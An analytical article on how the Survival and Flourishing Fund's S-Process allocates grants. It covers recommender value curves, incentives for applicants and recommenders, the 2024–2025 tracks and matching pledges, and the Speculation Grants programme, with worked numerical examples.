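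Grant sizes also depend on how much the funder trusts each recommender. Suppose the funder values the first dollar through A at 6 and the first dollar through B at 4, and both values fall to zero at $300,000. A then gets $140,000 to direct and B gets $60,000. X's grant rises to about $129,000 and Z's falls to $60,000. Y still gets about $11,000, but now from A.

SFF's 2021 announcement explains that the system is designed to generally favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. SFF has since also added an average, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes as a simulated extra recommender.

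One commenter on Mowshowitz's account argued that if the world is on course for disaster, funders should take bets with more varied results. This is a reason to prefer champions, since most group decisions make results less varied. The argument depends on how bad things would be without the grants, and relying on champions gives no protection against one who picks something harmful.

Mowshowitz worried that any one of the six recommenders could fund a project the others thought was harmful, because the program treated an applicant that a recommender considered useless much like one the recommender considered terrible. The AI Objectives Institute got $485,000 in the round even though Mowshowitz thought its work was harmful, believing it wanted to use AI to enforce a political agenda. One of its founders replied that it was trying hard not to have one and had probably explained itself badly.

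He suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers as warnings, which the others could see and weigh as they chose. In the illustration, suppose A thinks funding Z does harm and values every dollar to it at −6. Z gets nothing if the funder averages the curves, but under turn-taking it still gets its $89,000 unless the warning changes B's mind.

In practice, warnings sometimes stopped grants. Several organisations that recommenders had first planned to fund got nothing after others argued that they were harmful. The recommenders also had an "ultimatum" for extreme cases. Mowshowitz thinks somebody would have used it if one particular organisation had been about to get money, but was not sure it would have worked.

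### What applicants have reason to do

Mowshowitz's advice to applicants was to ask for a lot of money, provided they could make a credible case for spending it. This follows from the shape of the curves. Suppose a recommender's money runs out when the best remaining use of a dollar is worth c. An applicant with a straight-line curve gets money until the value of its next dollar falls to c:

v(1 − x/L) = c, so x = L(1 − c/v)

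The grant is proportional to L. If v is 10 and c is 4, an applicant gets 60% of the amount it could use. With L at $200,000 that is $120,000, and with L at $400,000 it is $240,000. If the recommender instead thinks the project twice as good and raises v to 20, while L stays at $200,000, the grant rises only to $160,000. An applicant therefore gains more by convincing a recommender that it could use twice as much money than by convincing them that its first dollar would do twice as much good. (This assumes that the applicant takes a small part of the recommender's budget. A large grant would use up enough money to raise c.)

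Mowshowitz imagined a charity that can use $200,000 well but has no plans for more. If a recommender enters $200,000 as the point where extra money stops being useful, the charity will get less than it needs. If the charity can describe a use for more money, even just not having to fundraise next year, the recommender can enter $400,000, and the charity has a good chance of getting at least $200,000.

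The recommender chooses L, so an applicant can't raise it just by asking for more. But Mowshowitz thought the size of the request influenced recommenders, who did not come close to correcting for the effect of the curves. A recommender could bend the curve sharply to hit an exact amount, which he considered a hack and rather dishonest. SFF was planning to let recommenders enter any curve that falls steadily. This would help only recommenders who know what an applicant needs without relying on the applicant's word.

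The size of the request mattered even more in 2021 because money was plentiful. Any one recommender with control of all of it would have returned a substantial part. In the formula, plentiful money means a low c. If c is 1, an applicant with a v of 10 gets 90% of L, and an applicant with a v of 5 gets 80%. The second applicant's grant is nearly as large, even though its first dollar is only half as valuable. This fits Mowshowitz's impression that the test was mostly pass or fail. An enthusiastic recommender helped, but an applicant could get a large grant if just one recommender thought it was better than doing nothing.

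Grants made this way can also encourage organisations to grow when they should not. An organisation that gets more money than it needs is under pressure to spend it, because donors may otherwise stop giving. The recommenders told some grantees not to feel obliged to spend the money soon, but Mowshowitz did not know whether this would help. A commenter suggested founding organisations for a single project of 6 to 18 months, with a promise to close afterwards and an outside evaluation of the results. Mowshowitz was wary of judging people on known metrics, because they would start to aim at the metrics.

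The rest of his advice concerns how recommenders judge applicants when they have little time:

- **Be easy to understand.** It helped to have a familiar kind of plan, such as writing papers on AI policy, and a record of small, concrete successes. Mowshowitz thought this discouraged ambitious projects that would probably fail but would be worth a great deal if they worked.
- **Know insiders.** People close to the field know that SFF exists and what it likes. Recommenders also rely on their own impressions of applicants and on those of people they trust, because checking a stranger takes time.
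- **Avoid alarming anyone.** Obvious risks of harm counted heavily against an applicant, and so did a bad reputation or a link to somebody who made the recommenders uncomfortable.
- **Don't be caught lying.** The recommenders spent a good deal of time on one organisation's disputed calculation.

By Mowshowitz's count, most of the money went to organisations that were openly part of effective altruism, the movement to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. SFF has no formal link to the movement. Mowshowitz is not an effective altruist and disagrees deeply with the movement, so he was especially likely to notice its influence. But he praised the other recommenders, most of whom thought in broadly the movement's terms, for taking the job seriously and cooperating. Readers can't tell from the list of grants whether insiders were favoured or had better projects, because it leaves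 out the applicants who got nothing.

The rule on conflicts limits only part of this advantage, because when a recommender stands aside from his own organisation, colleagues who know him can still fund it. Mowshowitz had to stand aside from Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, because he wrote for the site and had a close friend on the team. He believes this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. Lightcone, which is led by Habryka, another of the six recommenders, still got $880,000. The LTFF, where Habryka was also a manager, got $1,417,000, the largest total in the round.

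Some readers thought Mowshowitz was himself inconsistent about insiders. He had written that people should be sceptical when the best use of money turns out to be funding a community of people like them, and a commenter pointed out that his case for Lightcone looked like an example. He had already said in the account that Lightcone's plans would make life better for people like him and that he probably shouldn't be the one to decide on its funding. Another reader objected that strong phrases such as "deeply, deeply wrong" make careful judgement harder. Mowshowitz answered that he meant "mistaken" and that a movement can be unusually good and still get important things wrong.

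The disputed calculation came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The complaint was that the calculation averaged several estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war but did not lower the result for each future year that passed without one. A commenter illustrated the effect with a yearly risk that is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. Applying the average of 10.5% every year gives a 67% chance of war within a decade, while calculating the ten-year chance for each case and then averaging gives about 49%.

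The organisation at first denied making a mistake, saying its main source had already accounted for the years without war. It later revised its model and reported that its work still compared well with AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the dispute cost it a substantial amount, although it still got $979,000. He largely excused the problem because his own calculation also favoured the project and he thought grantmakers put a lot of pressure on organisations to make such claims.

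Someone with several years of grantmaking experience called the account one of the most important things for aspiring grantmakers in this field to read, but it is one recommender's view of one round. Readers can check the effect of L with arithmetic, but the claims about insiders and reputation depend on what Mowshowitz noticed.

Mowshowitz thought much of the problem was a lack of time, and that some six- and seven-figure grants received remarkably little investigation. If he served again, he would hire assistants to look into every organisation before the recommenders started. One reader had been hoping for a while that SFF and EA Funds would try this. Mowshowitz worried, though, that assistants might push the decisions further towards projects that are easy to evaluate.

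### Whether a recommender can gain by misreporting

Exaggeration is less useful when recommenders take turns than when a committee averages their scores. An LTFF manager could get a project funded by scoring it 5 instead of 3. But if B in the illustration multiplied every number by ten, the grants would stay the same, because the program uses B's numbers only to decide where B's own money goes next.

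Simple averaging has no such protection. If B multiplied every number by ten before the funder averaged the curves, X would lose its $93,000, Z would get about $143,000, and Y would get about $57,000. To guard against this, SFF's Synthetic Mean Recommender weights the curves so that every recommender has equal influence.

A different weakness of turn-taking is that a recommender can leave a good applicant for somebody else to fund. Suppose recommenders A and B each have $100,000 and share a favourite, W, with v = 10 and L = $100,000. A's second choice is X and B's is Z, each with v = 6 and L = $200,000, and neither sees any value in the other's second choice. A can report W's value honestly or pretend to see none.

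| | W | X | Z | Value to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | $61,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | 768 |
| A hides support for W | $54,000 | $100,000 | $46,000 | 843 |
| B hides support for W | $54,000 | $46,000 | $100,000 | 638 |
| Both hide support for W | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 450 |

The last column sums A's true value for every dollar, with money counted in thousands. A gains about 10% by hiding support for W, because B's money then replaces about three-quarters of what A would have given. B could do the same, but if both hide their support, their shared favourite gets nothing and both do much worse than if they had been honest. Separate donors can make the same mistake, and the S-Process prevents it only if the recommenders report their real views.

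A gains only because the program moves B's money in response. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Funding Public Goods via Best-Response Dynamics*, model a related problem in which several agents each divide a sum among charities. An agent's best response is the division that suits it best, given what the others have done. In the honest case, A's money is already a best response to B's. If B's grants stayed fixed, moving A's money from W to X would lower the value to A from 768 to 708. But when A hides support for W, the program raises B's grant to W from about $30,000 to $54,000.

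Recommenders might also hide their support for one applicant to reduce another's grant. When A hides support for W, Z's grant falls from $70,000 to $46,000. Mowshowitz felt this sort of temptation most when someone else was considering a grant he thought was harmful. By the last meeting, the recommenders could see roughly what everyone would fund, and he wrote that strategic options were "abundant".

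Habryka answers that the funder acts last, so a funder who notices that a recommender has praised an applicant but left it for others to fund can send less money through that recommender. In the example, if the funder cut A's budget by a quarter, A would no longer benefit from the lie. Recommenders who act strategically also risk not being invited back. But a recommender may have honest reasons to change a curve late in the round, and a funder can't always tell these from strategy. Mowshowitz reported that he tried to avoid strategic behaviour and that everyone else in his round did too. This is plausible in a small group of people who expect to work together again, but he had no way to check it.

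Recommenders can also distort the results without meaning to. Mowshowitz thinks honest estimates of impact would differ by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered numbers that far apart. If A valued X's first dollar at 100 and Y's at 1, X would get $198,000 of its possible $200,000 before Y got anything. With the values of 10 and 4 in the first illustration, Y starts getting money once X has $120,000. Recommenders who keep their numbers close together therefore spread the money over more applicants than they would if they entered their real estimates.

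One of Mowshowitz's proposals would make it harder for recommenders to leave a shared favourite for somebody else to fund. Before giving recommenders their budgets, the program would fund the applicants that most of them would support if they controlled all the money. If one of six recommenders hid their support for a popular applicant, the other five would usually still be enough to get it funded from the common pot. He did not claim to have a full solution, and the mathematical fixes he tried to work out all gave recommenders other terrible incentives.

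## What one round funded: SFF in 2025

In 2025 SFF ran a single round with one funder, Jaan Tallinn, and recommended $34.33 million for 88 projects, making it the fund's largest round up to then. The yearly totals below come from a copy of SFF's homepage in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. The round totals and estimates up to 2024 come from SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

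| Year | Total ($M) | Each round, with SFF's advance estimate ($M) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 2 | 2.0 (1–2) |
| 2020 | 5 | 1.8 (0.8–1.5) and 3.6 (2.5–3) |
| 2021 | 20 | 9.8 (9–10) and 9.6 (8–12) |
| 2022 | 16 | 8.1 (5–10) and 10 (8) |
| 2023 | 33 | 21 (10) and 21.3 (9–21) |
| 2024 | 41 | 19.9 (5–15) and 4.1 (1–4) |
| 2025 | 35 | 34.9 (10–20) |

The two sets of figures don't match exactly. The 2022 rounds add up to $18 million, for example, and the second round of 2023 includes $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised.

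Excluding grants from its Initiative Committee, SFF's funding rose from about $24 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025. The overall total fell because the committee accounted for about $16.6 million in 2024, while the grants list on SFF's homepage shows no committee grants for 2025. The committee is a small group that includes Tallinn, SFF's advisers and a few anonymous voters, and it makes grants without taking applications.

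SFF has often given more than it estimated, sometimes twice as much. The estimates are loose because the funder decides the amount at the end, after seeing what more money would buy.

### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

In 2024 SFF split its recommenders into three tracks. Six sat on the Main Track, which worked as earlier rounds had. The Freedom Track and the Fairness Track each had three recommenders, chosen because they care especially about that value.

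The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) explains the reason for the Fairness and Freedom Tracks. SFF thinks the political left or right becomes the main champion of some values, so groups seeking consensus give those values too little weight, even when everyone would benefit from them. It calls a society fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power. The Fairness Track sought work on monopolies in AI, discrimination, and giving most of the world's people more say over AI. The Freedom Track sought work on free speech, privacy, property, and the right of self-governing territories to try different rules.

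Applicants could flag a proposal for either track, but recommenders on every track could fund any eligible applicant. The S-Process already let a single enthusiastic recommender fund a project that nobody else liked. The tracks changed who the enthusiasts were by reserving a quarter of the recommender seats for each value.

### How the work had changed since 2021

Mowshowitz served again in 2024, on the Freedom Track. (SFF's grants list also shows an unconditional gift of $200,000 from Tallinn to him that year, through the Initiative Committee, which may bear on his account of the fund.) In 2021 he had found few great opportunities and had enough money for all of them. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) writes that there were now more than twice as many applications, that they were better, and that nearly every applicant wanted to grow. He knew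 he would run out of money before he had funded even the applicants he was most excited about.

In the terms of the earlier formula, c had risen, so an applicant now had to beat a long list of good alternatives.

Recommenders had no more time than before. They met three or four times for three hours each and had well over 100 applicants to judge. Roughly $1 million depended on each person's decisions. For most applicants, Mowshowitz read the application once, looked at some of the links, and decided it was very unlikely to meet his bar. He spoke with a few by phone for 30 to 60 minutes each. He also used Claude, an AI model, but it was of limited help.

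He was most confident when he had one hard-to-fake signal, such as an accomplishment he could verify or someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it. He readily agreed that this favours insiders. He tried to correct for it but doubted he had done enough.

Applicants also seemed to have followed the advice in his first account. Many asked for far more than they had ever spent and told a neat story that linked them to credible people, so he went through the requests again to reward modest ones and mark down aggressive ones.

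New software let recommenders build a curve out of several straight segments, so they could give an applicant's first $100,000 a very high value and any money after that almost none. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for more still helped applicants on average, but less than it had in 2021.

The tracks left Mowshowitz with only two other recommenders to compare notes with, which made it hard to divide up the reading. He also found it hard to decide what counted as promoting freedom. For instance, rules on AI might restrict people now but spare them harsher rules later. When he asked how much weight to give freedom, he was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. Few applications made a strong case on freedom, so he moved those few up his list and otherwise funded whatever seemed best.

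After its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), a list to show other donors what more money could have supported.

### Twelve recommenders and an average

The 2025 round kept the three tracks. Nine of the twelve recommenders agreed to let the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their names:

- **Main Track:** Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two anonymous recommenders. Bourgon and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
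- **Freedom Track:** Nell Watson, Mowshowitz and one anonymous recommender.
- **Fairness Track:** Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender, in use since 2024, allocates its own pool of money using the average of all twelve people's curves. As in the earlier illustration, averaging helps applicants that many people like but nobody strongly favors.

The average also gives recommenders a reason to rate applicants they will never fund themselves. Mowshowitz did so in 2024 for that reason, although he based many of those ratings on a single reading. Averaging won't correct a mistake that all twelve recommenders make because they skimmed the same unclear application.

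### How matching pledges raised an applicant's evaluation

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025. An applicant could ask for part of its funding as a pledge from Tallinn to match outside donations, at a rate the applicant chose between 0.25x (25 cents for each outside dollar) and 4x ($4 for each dollar). SFF wanted applicants to rely less on SFF and other donors to give more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an organisation that asks for $35,000 as an ordinary grant and hopes to raise $50,000 elsewhere at a 2x match, so the matching pledge can be at most $100,000. If the round's recommendation is $20,000, all of it comes as an ordinary grant. If it is $100,000, the organisation gets $35,000 as an ordinary grant and a matching pledge of $65,000.

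Applicants who chose a pledge got a better evaluation. SFF's outline of the calculation, which it says may change, goes like this:

1. The program works out everyone's grant as if there were no matching.
2. For each applicant, it adds up the value of that grant on the recommenders' curves.
3. It does the same for the grant plus the outside donations that it expects the pledge to account for.
4. It divides the second value by the first to get a "leverage multiplier".
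5. It multiplies each recommender's curve for that applicant by this number and runs the simulation again.

The size of the boost depends on how much money the recommenders think the applicant can use. On a straight-line curve, the first x dollars are worth v(x − x²/2L), for x up to L. Suppose v is 10 and the first run gives the applicant $100,000, all of it as a pledge that the applicant claims in full.

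| Matching rate | Outside money needed | Multiplier if L = $200,000 | Multiplier if L = $600,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | $25,000 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 1x | $100,000 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 0.25x | $400,000 | 1.33 | 3.18 |

The smaller applicant gains nothing by going below 1x, because the recommenders see no use for giving it more money. At 1x, its recommendation rises from $100,000 to $125,000 if c stays the same. The larger applicant's curve more than triples at 0.25x. Pledges therefore add to the advantage the S-Process already gave applicants with room to grow.

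The calculation credits the pledge with outside money that might have come anyway. A donation that arrives between the announcement and the deadline counts even if the donor had already planned it before the pledge or had never heard of the pledge. An applicant can exclude its regular donors from the match but doesn't have to.

In the 2025 results, 29 applicants had matching pledges, worth $8.83 million in total, and 22 of them chose a rate of 1x. To claim the full amount, the 29 applicants would have to raise about $15.4 million elsewhere, including $9.1 million by the four that chose 0.25x. Another $0.88 million of the round was in pledges SFF had already made through Speculation Grants, its faster programme. Together, these pledges made up 28% of the $34.33 million round and would reach applicants only if other donors gave too.

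### The plan and the outcome

Before each round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published an estimate for every track. In millions of dollars:

| | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic Mean | none | 1.69 | none | 3.58 |
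| Total recommended | 5–15 | 19.01 | 10–20 | 34.33 |

The Freedom Track directed about three and a half times the top of its range, while the Fairness Track directed slightly less than the bottom of its range. Freedom Track recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track.

The funder decides how much goes through each recommender, so the simplest explanation is that Tallinn valued what the Freedom recommenders wanted to fund. But recommenders can also leave money unspent, and the published totals don't separate the two effects.

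Not all of the $14 million Tallinn gave through the Freedom Track went to projects aimed at freedom. Applications aimed only at freedom got $1.11 million from all sources, and those aimed at both values got $10.71 million. Even if every dollar of that had come from the Freedom Track, its recommenders would still have sent at least $2.2 million to other projects. Applications aimed at neither value got $18.91 million, more than half the total. SFF remarked that recommenders had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinction meant less. Mowshowitz had done the same the year before. By 2025, the Freedom Track looked more like a second general panel, with three members and a large budget, than a fund for a particular value.

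About $29.4 million, or 86% of the money, went to AI, judging by the recipients' recent work. The figure could be between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, because some organisations work in several fields. Biosecurity got about $2.6 million. The rest went to other fields, including forecasting, longevity and fertility.

### Three grants

These three grants came from very different combinations of recommenders. The last column shows what each applicant received a year earlier, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 results.

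| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | 2025 total | 2024 total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACS Research | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 | $706,000 | $64,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 | $383,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 | $54,000 |

**ACS Research**, an AI alignment group, got 98% of its money from the Freedom Track. The S-Process is supposed to allow this. At least one of three recommenders wanted to fund the group, and it didn't matter much whether the other nine agreed. The others may also have liked ACS, but they would have had less reason to add money once the Freedom Track had covered most of what it needed. In 2024, by contrast, $52,000 of the group's $64,000 came from the Synthetic Mean.

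FAR AI got 74% of its money from the Synthetic Mean, or nearly a fifth of the Synthetic Mean's budget, probably because many recommenders thought well of it and few put it first. Matching probably helped too. FAR AI took $719,000 as a pledge at 0.25x, the rate with the most leverage, and had to raise about $2.9 million elsewhere to claim it all. The Centre for the Governance of AI also chose 0.25x and got the second-largest sum from the Synthetic Mean. But a low rate was not enough by itself, since two other applicants chose 0.25x and got little or nothing from the Synthetic Mean.

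MIRI is the hardest case to interpret because its two leaders, Bourgon and Soares, sat on the Main Track. Under the 2021 conflict rule, they could not have sent MIRI any money. If SFF applied the same rule in 2025, MIRI's $46,000 from the Main Track came from the other four recommenders. Outsiders can't check this because the table gives only track totals.

The rule may have lowered the Main Track's figure by removing two likely supporters, but MIRI got nothing from the Main Track in 2024 either, and none of the three publicly named Main Track recommenders that year worked at MIRI. The other recommenders may have preferred other applicants, or seen that the Freedom Track was already funding MIRI.

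The table also does not show why Freedom Track money for MIRI rose from $54,000 to $1.561 million, or which of the track's three recommenders backed it. Watson and Mowshowitz served on that track in both years. In 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that MIRI's needs exceeded his budget and that he preferred to save money for applicants who would find it harder to raise funds elsewhere. By 2025 the track was directing four times as much money, and MIRI had asked for a pledge, which raised its evaluation. SFF's later grants list marks the full $1.607 million as a pledge, so MIRI had to raise money from others to claim any of it.

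The conflict rule still allowed colleagues who knew Bourgon and Soares to fund MIRI. The separation between tracks that Mowshowitz complained about in 2024 might have limited the effect of such ties, but SFF lets recommenders talk freely to one another outside the meetings.

Lightcone Infrastructure had the opposite pattern to MIRI, receiving $1,245,000 from the Main Track and $26,000 from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz recused himself from decisions about Lightcone in 2021, but whether he did so again in 2025 is not public. Both organizations received most of their money from a track where the person with the known tie did not sit. That would be expected if the rule worked as intended, but differences of opinion between the tracks could produce the same result.

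Some ties are harder to see because projects without their own legal charity often receive grants through another organisation. The Main Track recommended $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, for example, and MIRI was to receive half of the programme's $593,000 total on its behalf. SFF did not publish who, if anyone, recused themselves from that decision.

### Judging the choices from outside

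Twelve people in three groups could all fund the same applicants. Just over half of the 88 recommendations got at least 90% of their money from one track, and only six got money from all three tracks and the Synthetic Mean. These numbers exaggerate how much the recommenders disagreed, because two recommenders with identical opinions can fund different applicants when they take turns. An applicant's total is also a poor measure of how good recommenders thought it was, since it depends on how much the applicant could use, what it had already received and whether it chose a pledge.

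Open objections are easier to interpret, and only two recommendations drew any. At least one recommender publicly disowned a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology. At least two disowned the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, which still got $667,000, mostly from the Main Track. A committee that averaged scores, as the LTFF's managers did, might well have turned Ovelle down. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on whether its supporters were right about the company.

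Recommenders may publish their own first and final curves if they protect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy. If several did so, outsiders could see how far the recommenders agreed before any money was paid, and whether discussion brought them closer. To find out whether they chose well, someone would also need to follow the applicants that got nothing, which the list leaves out, and compare them with the funded ones. SFF could not have included such a comparison in its announcement, because more than half of the money had yet to be paid.

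## Speculation Grants: individual decisions inside SFF

An S-Process round takes six to eight months from announcement to results, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and payment comes later. In 2026, applications to the main round closed on 22 April, and SFF planned to announce the results in September and pay by the end of the year. That is too late for an organisation that will run out of money in June.

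SFF therefore gives budgets for faster grants to some individuals, whom it now calls speculators. Each can approve a Speculation Grant alone, although SFF expects them to tell the other speculators. The programme began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers, who had roughly $4 million between them. SFF ran two rounds a year then, but it has run one main round a year since 2024, so applicants who miss the deadline now wait longer for the next one.

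The first grants, listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, went to varied projects. The Language Model Safety Fund got $340,000 in two grants, and several programmes that teach mathematics got between $10,000 and $57,000 each. SFF warned that individuals had chosen these grants, not a committee that reflected the values of the whole fund.

### Who the speculators are

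Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers picks each speculator, and Tallinn's donations pay for all the grants. The programme has grown a good deal:

| | Speculators | Combined budget | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | about 20 | about $4M | about $200,000 |
| Later, undated | about 20 | about $10M | about $500,000 |
| February 2025 | about 40 | about $20M | about $500,000 |

The last row comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), which also gives $400,000 as a typical budget. The row above it comes from *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, which SFF posted on the Effective Altruism Forum after many organisations emailed to ask for fast funding.

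Speculators may stay anonymous. In February 2025, 18 of about 40 had agreed to let SFF publish their names, including Mowshowitz, Soares, and the programme's designers, Critch and Habryka. SFF's lists of results give the size of each Speculation Grant but not who approved it, so outsiders can't tell from the lists whether that person had a conflict of interest. In 2025, for example, Lightcone got $150,000 and MIRI got $215,000, and a leader of each organisation was a speculator.

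Speculators never hold money. Each speculator's budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how far SFF plans to follow their suggestions.

### How a later round settles a budget

Applicants who want fast funding must still submit a full application, because the next round's recommenders will judge it too. The applicant ends up with the larger of the speculator's grant and the round's recommendation. If a speculator gives $50,000 and the round later recommends $200,000, the applicant gets another $150,000. If the round recommends only $20,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

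SFF also uses the round to adjust the speculator's budget. It records each Speculation Grant as an "impact future", a claim whose value the next round will fix. SFF says the rule isn't binding and may change. It explains the rule with an imaginary speculator called Alice, who has a budget of $200,000:

1. Alice approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000.
2. The next round's recommenders draw curves for Beta, as they do for other applicants.
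3. The program works out what the first $50,000 to Beta is worth on those curves, counting the most valuable dollar in the whole round as $1. If Alice is also a recommender, it leaves out her own curves. In SFF's example, Beta's $50,000 is worth $33,000.
4. Tallinn decides how much to add back to all the speculators' budgets together.
5. The program divides that sum among the Speculation Grants in proportion to their values from step 3.

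In SFF's example, Tallinn adds back three times the total value of the grants, so Alice gets $99,000 and ends with $249,000. The table below adds two invented colleagues who also started with $200,000 each.

| | Granted | Value in the round | Added back | New budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | $50,000 | $33,000 | $99,000 | $249,000 |
| Bob | $50,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $195,000 |
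| Carol | $50,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $156,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |

In this example, Tallinn adds back what the three speculators spent, so any increase in Alice's budget comes out of Bob's and Carol's. If the recommenders had thought every grant half as good, the three would have ended with the same budgets, as long as Tallinn still added back $150,000. With the total fixed, a speculator has to beat the others' average to gain budget. Tallinn alone decides whether the programme grows or shrinks.

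### What the rule rewards

SFF tells speculators that the best way to get a bigger budget is to make grants that recommenders in the next round will consider highly valuable. The round usually comes within a year, before most research projects have much to show, and SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards. Speculators therefore get bigger budgets for predicting other people's opinions of a project, which may differ from how well the project turns out. The predictions are harder because SFF brings in new recommenders each year.

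Grants that make little difference often increase a speculator's budget the most. Suppose the round would have given an applicant $300,000 anyway. A $50,000 Speculation Grant only brings part of that money forward, but it is likely to increase the speculator's budget. If the speculator instead funds a good project that the recommenders will reject, the project gets $50,000 it would never have had, but the speculator's budget shrinks by all or most of that amount. Bringing money forward can still matter a great deal to an organisation that would otherwise close or lose a new hire. SFF also lets speculators fund projects the round is unlikely to value, if they accept a smaller budget.

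The rule also favours small grants, because an applicant's first dollars are worth the most. Suppose an applicant's first dollar is the most valuable in the round and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000. A Speculation Grant of $50,000 is then worth about 88 cents per dollar on average, compared with 50 cents for a grant of $200,000. A speculator who spreads the same money over several strong applicants will usually do better than one who meets a single applicant's whole need.

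Some speculators can affect the results directly because they are also recommenders, as at least five of the twelve recommenders were in 2025. The program leaves out their curves when it values their own grants, but SFF doesn't say in its description whether it also leaves them out when it values other speculators' grants. If the program includes them, a recommender could gain a larger share by undervaluing those grants. With twelve recommenders the gain would be small, and there is no sign that anyone has tried it.

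A commenter on SFF's forum post raised the more worrying problem that a speculator might gain by backing a project that is probably harmful. Suppose speculators make 100 grants of $50,000 and Tallinn adds back the full $5 million. Recommenders value 99 of the grants equally. The other has a 90% chance of looking worthless to them and a 10% chance of looking 20 times as valuable as each of the others. If recommenders do value it that highly, it sets the standard for the most valuable dollar, the other grants count for less by comparison, and its speculator gets about $840,000. On average, the speculator gets back $84,000 for a $50,000 grant, even if the project would do more harm than good.

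The commenter's argument works only if a grant can't have a negative value in the settlement. SFF describes an upper limit on the value but no lower one. A speculator who made such a bet might also lose the other speculators' respect, and SFF warns that a badly judged grant can hurt the reputation of both the applicant and the speculator.

### How good the predictions have been

The settlement values would be the best evidence, but SFF doesn't include them in its round announcements. A rougher test is possible from the announcements, by comparing each Speculation Grant with what SFF later recommended for the same applicant in the round.

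| Speculation Grants to applicants on the final list | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $4.84M | $7.67M |
| Covered by the later recommendation | $3.99M | $7.08M |
| Above the later recommendation | $0.85M | $0.59M |
| Share covered | 82% | 92% |

These shares probably overstate how well the speculators did, because many of the grants were so small that almost any recommendation would cover them. In 2024, 71 applicants on the list had Speculation Grants, and 40 of those grants were for exactly $10,000 or $20,000.

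The totals also leave out applicants who got a Speculation Grant but no recommendation. In each year, seven applicants on the final list account for the whole amount above the recommendations. The 2025 round had about 120 proposals and recommended 88 projects, so roughly 30 applicants got nothing from it, and most of them probably had Speculation Grants. The speculators' success rate in 2025 was therefore closer to 75% than to 92% when counted by applicant.

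The largest gap in 2024 between what speculators gave and what the round recommended was for the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University. Speculators gave it $480,000, and the round recommended $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $260,000 from speculators that year against a recommendation of $53,000. Speculators then gave it another $235,000 before the 2025 round, which recommended $85,000. They either thought the institute was worth a smaller budget or expected the new recommenders to like it more.

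Some low recommendations reflect money from other sources. In the second round of 2023, SFF recommended $48,000 for MATS, which had a Speculation Grant of $885,000. Lightspeed Grants had already recommended about $298,000 for MATS, and SFF took that into account to avoid overfunding applicants. Still, the two recommendations totaled about $346,000, or 39% of the Speculation Grant.

The growth of the budgets isn't much evidence that the speculators predict well either. It shows that Tallinn wanted a bigger programme, but he can enlarge it whether or not they do.

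### Speculation Grants as an entrance test

In 2024 SFF also began using Speculation Grants to screen applicants to its rounds. Applicants had to request one, and only those who received one were guaranteed consideration by the recommenders. Mowshowitz, who has been both a speculator and a recommender, puts the minimum at $10,000, which explains why so many of that year's grants were for exactly that sum.

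The test saves the recommenders time, because they must at least skim every application with a Speculation Grant but can ignore the rest. Mowshowitz called the test a strong quality filter and credited it with part of the improvement he noticed between 2021 and 2024. A single champion is enough here too, since an applicant needs only one of about 40 people to say yes.

In its 2024 announcement, SFF told speculators not to drastically change how they review applications. Before 2024, an applicant who was refused a speculation grant could still compete in the round, but now a refusal usually keeps the application from reaching the recommenders at all. The speculator may also have based that refusal partly on a guess about what the recommenders would like.

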